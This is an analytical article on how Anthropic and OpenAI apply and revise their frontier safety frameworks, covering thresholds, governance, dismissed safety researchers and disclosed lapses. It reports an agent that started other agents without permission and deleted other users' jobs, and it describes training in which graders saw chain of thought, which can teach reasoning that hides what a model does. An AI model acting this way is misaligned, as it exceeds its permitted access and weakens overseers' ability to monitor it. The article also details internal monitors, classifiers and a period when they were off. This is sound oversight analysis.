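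A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible because the company declared the threshold met based on its pace of progress, which can include gains it expects from later models. It did not think Mythos 5.2 itself was close to replacing all of its research scientists and engineers.

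It makes sense to count forecasts because, if Anthropic waited for the benchmark trend to prove a doubling, it would decide on safeguards months after it needed them. The company acknowledged in its prospectus that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators."

But a forecast is also much harder for outsiders to check. In the filing, Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It also redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's study. Outsiders cannot tell whether new results arrived between November 2 and November 10 or whether the company reinterpreted the same results.

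ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a November 5 statement in which McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks," including where it stood against the RSP. Others could check the determination only if Anthropic included the baseline it used, the pace it forecast and the share of the acceleration it attributes to AI.

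### What version 3.4 of the policy required

The RSP has two lists of measures for this threshold, one for Anthropic and a more demanding one for the whole industry. Under the industry list, a developer should make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could cause a catastrophe by using its models or stealing their weights, and that its own employees, including the chief executive, couldn't either. The developer should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic recommends these standards but does not commit to meeting them unilaterally.

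Anthropic's list for itself is mostly projects. The company plans ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and systematic tests of how its models behave. It wants its staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. It also aims for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for problems.

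Anthropic had made some progress on the last of these before November. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked each action before the agent carried it out. The monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analyzed. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. These figures don't measure how much misbehavior both systems missed.

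The RSP's firmer duties depend on its definition of a "highly capable" model, which is one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold. The policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such a model. In November, Anthropic concluded that the company had met the threshold but did not name a model that had. Read literally, the policy may therefore not yet require the outside review, even though Anthropic has declared the crossing that was supposed to trigger it. Anthropic could close this gap by treating its next Risk Report as if the requirement applied.

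Two provisions about competitors could require a delay. The first, which also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop," applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, and it requires Anthropic to match their precautions. Neither condition seems to hold in late 2026, because Amodei put the leading American companies only a few months apart, and strong evidence about every rival's safeguards would be very hard to get.

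Anthropic must still publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so the next is due by about mid-February 2027. In it, the company has to discuss whether it has crossed the threshold and whether it meets the standards it recommends to the industry, and explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the same risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analyzed publicly, which could happen before the next Risk Report is due.

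Anthropic may have been late to declare that it had crossed the threshold. If it crossed by July 15, as METR thought plausible, it took almost four months to say so. But under the RSP, the threshold is met only when Anthropic determines that it is, so even a long delay would not clearly be a breach. That leaves outsiders little to enforce. Anthropic also had little reason to avoid a declaration, because declaring did not oblige it to stop anything.

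### The six-week delay and the 14-day wait

On November 30, Amodei (2026) nevertheless announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would postpone pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if its safeguards were not ready by January.

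Anthropic spent part of the time on items from its own list. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, after moving dozens earlier. It also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Fixing that many issues took a great deal of work, but the number also shows how many weaknesses had been present at a company with some of the world's most valuable software to protect.

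Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Business Standard describes this as an experiment by one company. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* notes that Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. He also said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time.

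Very little of this was compulsory under version 3.4.

| Step | Status under the RSP |
|---|---|
| A new Risk Report by about mid-February 2027 | Required |
| Work on security, monitoring and alignment | Planned by Anthropic, with no fixed standard to reach |
| METR's review of the August report | Voluntary, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust had requested it |
| METR's 11-week study | Voluntary |
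| Delay of at least six weeks in pre-training | Voluntary |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research | Voluntary |
| Pause in general releases of new frontier models | Voluntary |

The delay is the more substantial of the two steps, because six weeks is a large part of a lead that may be only a few months long. But the delay applies to pre-training, so it does not by itself prevent Anthropic from improving its existing models.

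The wait probably slows research very little, because researchers can go on using the previous model in the meantime. Suppose that they work at twice the baseline pace with the old model and would work at 2.2 times that pace with the new one. Over 14 days, the company gives up:

(2.2 − 2.0) × 14 = 2.8

That is less than three days of progress at the baseline pace. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lose 12 to 18 days of progress. The loss would be larger if each new model sped up research by much more than the last, which is also when a wait would be most useful.

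The two-week wait may be more useful as time for staff to check the model, because a flawed model that starts work on its successor immediately could pass on its flaws before anyone notices them. It is doubtful that 14 days is long enough, given how much trouble both companies have had testing their newest models under time pressure.

Anthropic has told investors that it is considering changes to the RSP that would preserve human control over the development of frontier models. Unless it writes the 14-day wait into the policy, it can shorten or abandon the wait without breaching anything.

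## Who decides inside the company, and where commitments have lapsed

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the RSP, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development can go ahead. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the decision. Both companies also have advisers, directors and complaint channels, but few of these can stop a release.

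### Who can overrule whom

Once OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group determines that a model has crossed a threshold, it reads a second report, on the planned safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. Under OpenAI's framework, leadership then makes the final decision, which includes accepting any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a release by withholding its advice.

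The leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, and the leadership decides whether to reappoint them, so a member who resists a release the chief executive wants may not be in the group for the next one. OpenAI defends the rotation as a way to bring in fresh perspectives. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the company had placed all its safety governance under the group. The head of OpenAI's Preparedness team had left that role weeks earlier, less than a year after replacing a predecessor the company had reassigned.

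Only the board can overrule the leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework doesn't require the board to approve a release in advance, even for a model at the Critical level. To stop a release, the directors have to step in quickly and on their own initiative. OpenAI released Astra, for example, two days after designating it.

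At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision on a Risk Report and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterward. The main exception is that the board and the trust must both approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the same risks anyway. The trust can also demand an outside review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers.

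Anthropic's policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree. It also does not explicitly empower the board or the trust to reverse an ordinary decision. A board can always overrule or replace a chief executive under its general powers, but doing so because of one risk assessment would be drastic.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has conflicting duties. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves development decisions under it, and receives reports of violations. Anthropic has given the post to co-founders, who have the standing to refuse a release but also helped build the business that a refusal would slow.

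| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises? | Safety Advisory Group | In-house experts and internal reviewers |
| Who decides? | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who must approve in advance? | Nobody else | Board and trust, if the case depends heavily on rivals' conduct |
| Who has an explicit power to reverse? | Board | Nobody |
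| Who settles unclear wording? | Safety Advisory Group, on whether the framework covers a model | Responsible Scaling Officer |

### What counts as safe enough

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm by considering how capable the model is, what harm could follow, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already pose. OpenAI chooses a measure and a required score for each safeguard, but its framework sets no numerical limit on the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place.

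Suppose that vetting keeps out 95 percent of would-be attackers, the model refuses 90 percent of the dangerous requests from those who get in, and monitoring stops 80 percent of the rest. If these protections fail independently, the share of attempts that succeed is:

0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001

One attempt in 1,000 gets through. That might be acceptable if attackers make 50 attempts a year, but probably not if they make 50,000. The calculation also depends heavily on the safeguards failing independently. If a single fault turns off both refusals and monitoring, only the vetting is left, and 5 percent of attempts succeed, 50 times as many as before.

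Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should also keep its further recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This guidance is sensible when two safeguards work equally well, but it could discourage the group from recommending a halt when the evidence is unclear.

Anthropic recommends that all developers in the industry be able to make a "strong argument" for safety. At its lower weapons threshold, for example, a developer should be able to argue strongly that using the model or stealing its weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard at that threshold but does not guarantee it.

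For its own decisions, Anthropic has to explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks, so it could accept a large risk if the benefits were larger. OpenAI's test does not explicitly include benefits. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment looks like, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

### Raising an objection from inside

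Employees are often the only people who can tell that a company is not doing what it has promised. Anthropic's staff can report a suspected violation of the RSP anonymously or by name, and can choose among recipients who include at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation and to update the board on such reports every quarter. In March 2026, it published a revised reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

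At least 200 Anthropic employees receive each Risk Report without redactions, which gives many people a chance to notice a false claim. The company also commits to hiring an outside party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, though the check does not cover whether its decisions were good.

OpenAI's framework is much less detailed. Any employee can report a possible violation through a company-wide policy, and OpenAI promises to investigate reports and correct any violations it confirms. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

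Neither framework requires the company to publish how many complaints it receives or how it resolves them, so outsiders learn about dissent mostly when someone leaves. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher announced that he was resigning because he thought the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly (WDBO, 2026).

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had pressed the company to preserve its ability to monitor how its models reason. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the investigation began after a September article reported that Astra's design improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak.

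OpenAI's security staff suspected the three researchers of giving an outside safety researcher information about the internal designs of its models, according to Wall Street Journal reporting carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to the outside researcher to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

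OpenAI maintains that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders added that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described publicly, but did not specify what it was. The leaders also denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns.

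The researchers deny breaking any rules and say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had supposedly mishandled. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. The researchers' letter to OpenAI says Balesni carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

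The public evidence does not show who is right. People might use disappearing messages to hide a leak or to avoid leaving copies of a legitimate conversation. OpenAI may have good legal reasons to withhold details about former employees, but without those details nobody outside the company can check its most serious claim. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against its critics.

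Other employees may become more cautious whichever account is correct. An employee who sees three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders, with no public explanation of which contact was allowed, may decide not to call an evaluator. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They also urged it to keep its promise to host outside safety assessors and to preserve its ability to monitor its models.

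OpenAI said that it strongly agreed with these recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi responds that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, and that only a signal that is hard to fake would reassure its staff. Clear rules protecting contact with evaluators would be a good start, because they would make it harder for OpenAI to punish such contact later.

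The dismissals do not by themselves show that OpenAI breached its Preparedness Framework. Firing someone for reporting a violation of the framework would show a breach, but the researchers have publicly described broader disagreements about monitoring and openness.

### Anthropic's filters stayed off for 11 months

The lapses that Anthropic reported in October 2024 were small. It had finished its evaluations three days late, left out some elicitation techniques, and replaced the autonomy tests named in its policy without updating the policy. In one area, its tests were not designed to establish the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and make its policy more flexible. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

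Anthropic disclosed a much larger lapse in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers it relies on to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

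The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious conversations. The third protection, vetting, was also weak. Outside vendors hired the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even the relatively unskilled attackers covered by Anthropic's lower weapons threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

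Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read all of the other 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have been used for either harmless or harmful purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

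This is fairly reassuring, but the red-teaming transcripts deserved a closer look. A red-teaming job would have been ideal cover for someone seeking dangerous answers, and Anthropic named it as a likely way to get them. If none of 30 randomly chosen transcripts is concerning, up to 11 percent of all 378, or about 40, could still be, using the same 95 percent interval as for the test scores earlier. Reading the other 348 would have taken little effort compared with searching 133 million exchanges.

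The gap probably breached Anthropic's policy at the time, which required the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 until the company could show that the model was far enough below the threshold. The policy allowed lighter protection for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, provided that Anthropic relied on access controls and monitoring instead. On the contractor platforms, the access controls were poor and the monitoring was off. Under the policy, Anthropic would also "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if safeguards were not ready in time, but it could not do so here because it did not know about the gap.

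More approvals would not have helped, because Anthropic's reports described its safeguards incorrectly. In the month the gap opened, its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that the safeguards met the required standard. In February 2026, its first Risk Report rated the biological risk as very low without considering the contractor platforms, a rating Anthropic has since changed to low. Questioning the reasoning in these documents, however closely, would not have shown the executives, the board or the trust that the description of the safeguards was wrong.

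Anthropic learned of a second failure on the same platforms from an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access route had been open for several weeks.

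thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through several other failures that the company disclosed in August. In some training runs, for instance, the system that scored the model's answers could also see its chain of thought. This can teach a model to write reasoning that earns a good score, even if that reasoning hides what it is doing. It affected an estimated 5.1 percent of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic had previously believed that it had removed almost all such leaks, only to find more.

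In another case, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task in a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that could act without asking permission, and Anthropic noticed only after one of them had deleted other users' jobs. These failures weakened the monitoring that Anthropic's safety arguments depend on, though they did not violate a threshold commitment.

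### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. For a model at that level, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The group argued that OpenAI had not put them in place and had therefore also broken California law.

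OpenAI replied that it had complied. It considered the wording ambiguous and read the requirement as covering only models that combine High cybersecurity skill with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction. It had concluded from its tests and the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

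The framework mentions long-range autonomy in connection with High cybersecurity skill only where it describes the danger, and the list of required safeguards doesn't make it a condition. Another passage suggests that any model reaching High in any area needs a report on misalignment safeguards, which also counts against OpenAI's reading. In OpenAI's favor, the danger it described was a model getting around its monitoring and isolation, which is much less likely if the model cannot act alone for long.

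The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better, though OpenAI's is a plausible account of what it meant. Companies should be careful about relying on their intentions, because the public can only hold them to the written text. If OpenAI believed the condition belonged in the list of safeguards, it could have put it there before the release.

### Missed dates at Google and xAI

The best-known complaints about Google and xAI concern late documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until several weeks later. A group of British lawmakers accused the company of violating the commitments it made in Seoul. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

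The delays left outsiders unable to check whether a company had crossed a threshold without the safeguards it had promised, though neither delay shows that one did. During its delay, xAI had no final framework against which anyone could judge its models.

Most attempts to score compliance can measure only what companies disclose. In 2025, academic researchers graded 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House two years earlier. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but a company with excellent security would also have scored zero if it had not described that security publicly. Similarly, whether Anthropic's contractor filters were on or off would not have affected its score in such a study until it told the public about the gap.

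### What a breach shows about a developer

People care about past compliance largely because it may predict whether a developer is committed, meaning that it will keep its promises even when they become hard to keep. An observer might start with even odds that a developer is committed, and then see it keep a promise.

If the promise was cheap, such as publishing a system card on time, an uncommitted developer might well have kept it too. Say that a committed developer would comply 90 percent of the time and an uncommitted one 60 percent. The probability that the developer is committed rises only to 60 percent:

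0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

A costly promise, such as halting a major training run, separates the two much better. If a committed developer would comply 80 percent of the time and an uncommitted one only 20 percent, the probability rises to 80 percent:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8

With these figures, it takes three or four cases of easy compliance to match the evidence from one case that required a sacrifice, assuming each case adds new evidence. A company that publishes its fourth system card from the same template has shown little beyond what it showed with the first. Most of the compliance on record was easy. The Astra pauses required more sacrifice, but they are weaker evidence of commitment to the threshold itself because a security incident was part of the reason for them.

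Breaches work differently. A committed developer would break the cheap promise 10 percent of the time and an uncommitted one 40 percent. For the costly promise, the figures are 20 and 80 percent. The observer's estimate falls to the same level in both cases:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2

A company therefore gains little trust by keeping easy promises but can lose a lot by deliberately breaking them, because it has no good excuse. An evaluation that finishes three days late is almost no evidence of carelessness, since careful companies run late about as often as careless ones.

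Accidents such as the contractor gap are also weak evidence about commitment. If a committed developer has a 30 percent chance of such an accident and an uncommitted one has a 40 percent chance, an accident lowers the estimated probability that a developer is committed only from 50 to about 43 percent. The accident is stronger evidence about competence, which matters just as much to the public because a filter that is off blocks nothing, whether it was turned off by mistake or on purpose.

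Disclosure can more than make up for the damage. Suppose that after such an accident, a committed developer would tell the public 70 percent of the time and an uncommitted one 20 percent. The chance of an accident followed by disclosure is then 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the first and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for the second. An observer who reads the disclosure should raise the estimate to 72 percent:

0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.08) ≈ 0.72

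A company's silence lowers the figure slightly, to 46 percent, because the company may have had an accident and hidden it. Anthropic said that it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable. An outsider cannot tell whether the rivals' safeguards worked better or the rivals did not look as hard.

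A company deserves credit for disclosure only to the extent that it had a real choice. If both kinds of developer would have disclosed the accident 90 percent of the time, perhaps because a journalist was about to report it, the estimate stays at 43 percent. Anthropic's case is in between. The RSP requires Anthropic's Risk Reports to cover noteworthy departures from the company's earlier safeguards, but nobody outside the company seems to have known about the contractor gap, and Anthropic could have described it far more vaguely.

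A company can also admit to some failures and hide worse ones. Anthropic gave a version of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and asked it whether the draft of the August report left out anything important. The model's review, which Anthropic published, objected that the company had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about how well its models are aligned. The report moderately improved thezvi's opinion of Anthropic, but only on the assumption that the company was not leaving out the worst. Anthropic itself concluded from the contractor gap that it was more likely to have other problems it did not know about. It is reasonable to trust Anthropic's safeguards less than before, even while trusting its candor more.

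All of these estimates assume that a committed developer keeps to the text of its framework, which thezvi no longer expects of Anthropic or OpenAI. If a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, he would expect the company to change the threshold or find a way to ignore it, and he would expect it to treat a model that seemed dangerous as having crossed even if it technically hadn't. He thinks both companies have mostly made good release decisions so far, but he would still like them to honor a threshold when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry to release a model can easily persuade itself that the crossing doesn't count.

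## Changing the rules as models approach them

A company that thinks a crossing should not count can rewrite its threshold instead of ignoring it. Several of Anthropic's revisions came shortly before the rule they changed was due to apply. OpenAI has revised its framework far less often, and its model Astra reached Critical before the company had made the update it expected to make first.

### Who can amend a framework

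At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must also publish the new text and list the differences in a changelog. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to publish any change before it took effect. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) allows it to publish a change on the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

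OpenAI also publishes a changelog. Its Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of danger behind each threshold and can recommend updates to the framework. OpenAI called the framework a "living document" in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and again when it revised the text in 2025. Neither company needs outside consent to change its rules.

On March 31, 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Its public page of updates mentions only the replacement, a general commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. Readers have to open the policy's own changelog to learn that Anthropic dropped the earlier promise, and that it did so because it had found that thresholds do not fall into neat levels. Less than two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3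 protections. The old promise would arguably have required it to have tests ready for ASL-4 by then.

### A narrower security standard in May 2025

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security standard to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 under that standard, it rewrote a footnote from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) about its own employees.

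| | Version 2.1 (March 31, 2025) | Version 2.2 (May 14, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic promises controls against | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| The standard does not cover | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| A sophisticated insider is | Not defined | Anyone with lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access |

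The old exclusion covered the few highly skilled employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. The new one depends mainly on access, so an engineer who can request a few hours on the right system counts as sophisticated regardless of skill. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 50 have lasting access to those systems and another 150 can request it. The old wording might exclude one or two spies, while the new wording excludes all 200 of these employees, who are also the best placed to steal the weights.

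Anthropic argued that theft by employees added little to the danger. At its lower weapons threshold, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft. At the research threshold, it was worried about sabotage by the model itself. The argument is plausible, although an employee who leaked the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. It applied equally on March 31, when Anthropic published the stricter wording.

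Anthropic called the revision minor, and its changelog does not show whether the company's controls would have met the old standard. If they fell short, version 2.1 required Anthropic to find equally protective interim measures or, if it could not, to delete the weights. The new footnote may have spared Anthropic from these requirements, or it may have made no practical difference.

### The end of the commitment to pause

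Anthropic presented the whole of version 2.2 of its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, it separated the measures it will take whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | Safeguards that "keep risks below acceptable levels," or no training or deployment | Modest measures alone, plus industry standards that "we cannot commit to following" unilaterally |
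| If security is not ready | "we will pause training" until it is | No general duty to pause; delays only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| If AI dramatically speeds up AI research | At minimum, security against theft by states, and probably a case that the risks are acceptable | Research projects, better monitoring and Risk Reports; security against states is a recommendation |

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. The public faces the combined risk from all developers, so if one company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the company that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

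A footnote also weakened the old promise by letting Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out that the first version of the policy allowed such an exception only in an "extreme emergency" and that the second version broadened it.

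They still consider the end of the pause commitment a real loss. Under the commitment, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation. A pause would also have been a credible sign that the company thought the danger was serious, whereas a Risk Report in which it calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release would attract far less attention.

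Version 3.0 removed two other provisions at sensitive moments. One was AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job. On February 10, Anthropic reported that it found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed this threshold, and two weeks later it abolished the threshold. This looks bad but probably spared Anthropic very little work, since it already had the required security and had just published most of the required safety argument for Opus 4.6.

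The other provision, in Version 2.2, listed cyber operations as an ability that Anthropic would keep assessing and for which it would consider staged access. Anthropic dropped the entry from Version 3.0, and Williams and Freund found no explanation. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, a stronger response than the deleted entry would have required.

The largest effect of the February rewrite came in November, when Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met. The nearest equivalent in version 2.2, called AI R&D-5, required two years of average progress to fit into one. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to early 2024, computing power had grown 4.2-fold a year, algorithms had become 2.8 times as efficient, and improvements after training had added another factor of three:

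4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two such years in one would be a scaleup of 35², or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded down to 1,000.

It is unclear whether progress in late 2026 would have met this definition, which concerned the most capable model from any company. If it had, Anthropic would have needed security strong enough to stop thieves working for a state. According to Williams and Freund, the company had concluded that meeting some of its old commitments on its own would be prohibitively costly. Anthropic would probably have had to pause or use the footnote. Under the new version, its main obligations to the public were a set of projects and a Risk Report.

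### Thresholds redefined between April and July 2026

Anthropic revised the automated-research threshold again five weeks after version 3.0, which had set it at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year." Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopts the first meaning, which is also the more natural reading.

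Kwa's later analysis suggested that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers by the second quarter of 2026, when version 3.1 took effect. Under the productivity reading, the company might therefore have crossed the threshold within months.

Anthropic said version 3.1 did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but some of the edits went beyond clarification. Anthropic replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the pace of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. It made the threshold harder to meet by requiring that automation plausibly be a substantial cause of the speedup. But it also added a second way to meet the threshold, by building models that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost.

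Version 3.4 followed on July 8, when Anthropic added the second of its two baselines, the fastest extended pace it had seen without significant help from AI. Adding this baseline can only raise the threshold.

The reason was sound, since without the second baseline AI could trigger the threshold just by keeping a slowing field at its usual pace. But the timing was awkward, because the change took effect one week before July 15, the date by which METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. METR reached that view under the stricter wording, so under the old wording some people could reasonably have concluded that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, so the revision at most delayed the designation.

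Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on May 26, shortly before Claude Mythos 5. It explained only that the new definition would "better track the threat model of concern." Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a threat actor, such as a team with moderate resources and expert support, cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Under the current wording, a model meets it if it could replace a rare specialist on a well-resourced team, and the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

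The new definition requires less damage but more help from the model. A model that could replace a key virologist on a project to start another pandemic like COVID-19 would meet the new definition but not the old one. A model that gave an expert team many small advantages in building something far worse, but could not do any one specialist's job, would meet only the old one. Anthropic may be right that missing expertise is the main obstacle for such teams, but one line in a changelog is little explanation for changing the threshold in both ways.

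On April 29, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its powers over outside reviews, so not every revision that spring reduced Anthropic's duties or made them harder to apply.

### Persuasion and OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI had published only two versions of its framework by the time Astra reached Critical. In the second, from April 2025, it removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks. Under the first version, a model would have reached Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

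OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed a society-wide response. It kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi replied that the need for a wider response did not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. He also quoted output from OpenAI's own model o3 that described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing."

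There is little sign that OpenAI was trying to avoid having a model cross a threshold. Fortune (2025) mentions research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, but that is far from persuading almost anyone to act against their interests. OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to meet Californian and European legal requirements and lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas for which the company sets risk tiers.

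OpenAI strengthened other parts of its framework in the same revision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the new text for explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together, and for taking seriously the danger from misaligned models inside the company. But it objects that OpenAI rarely specified how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment."

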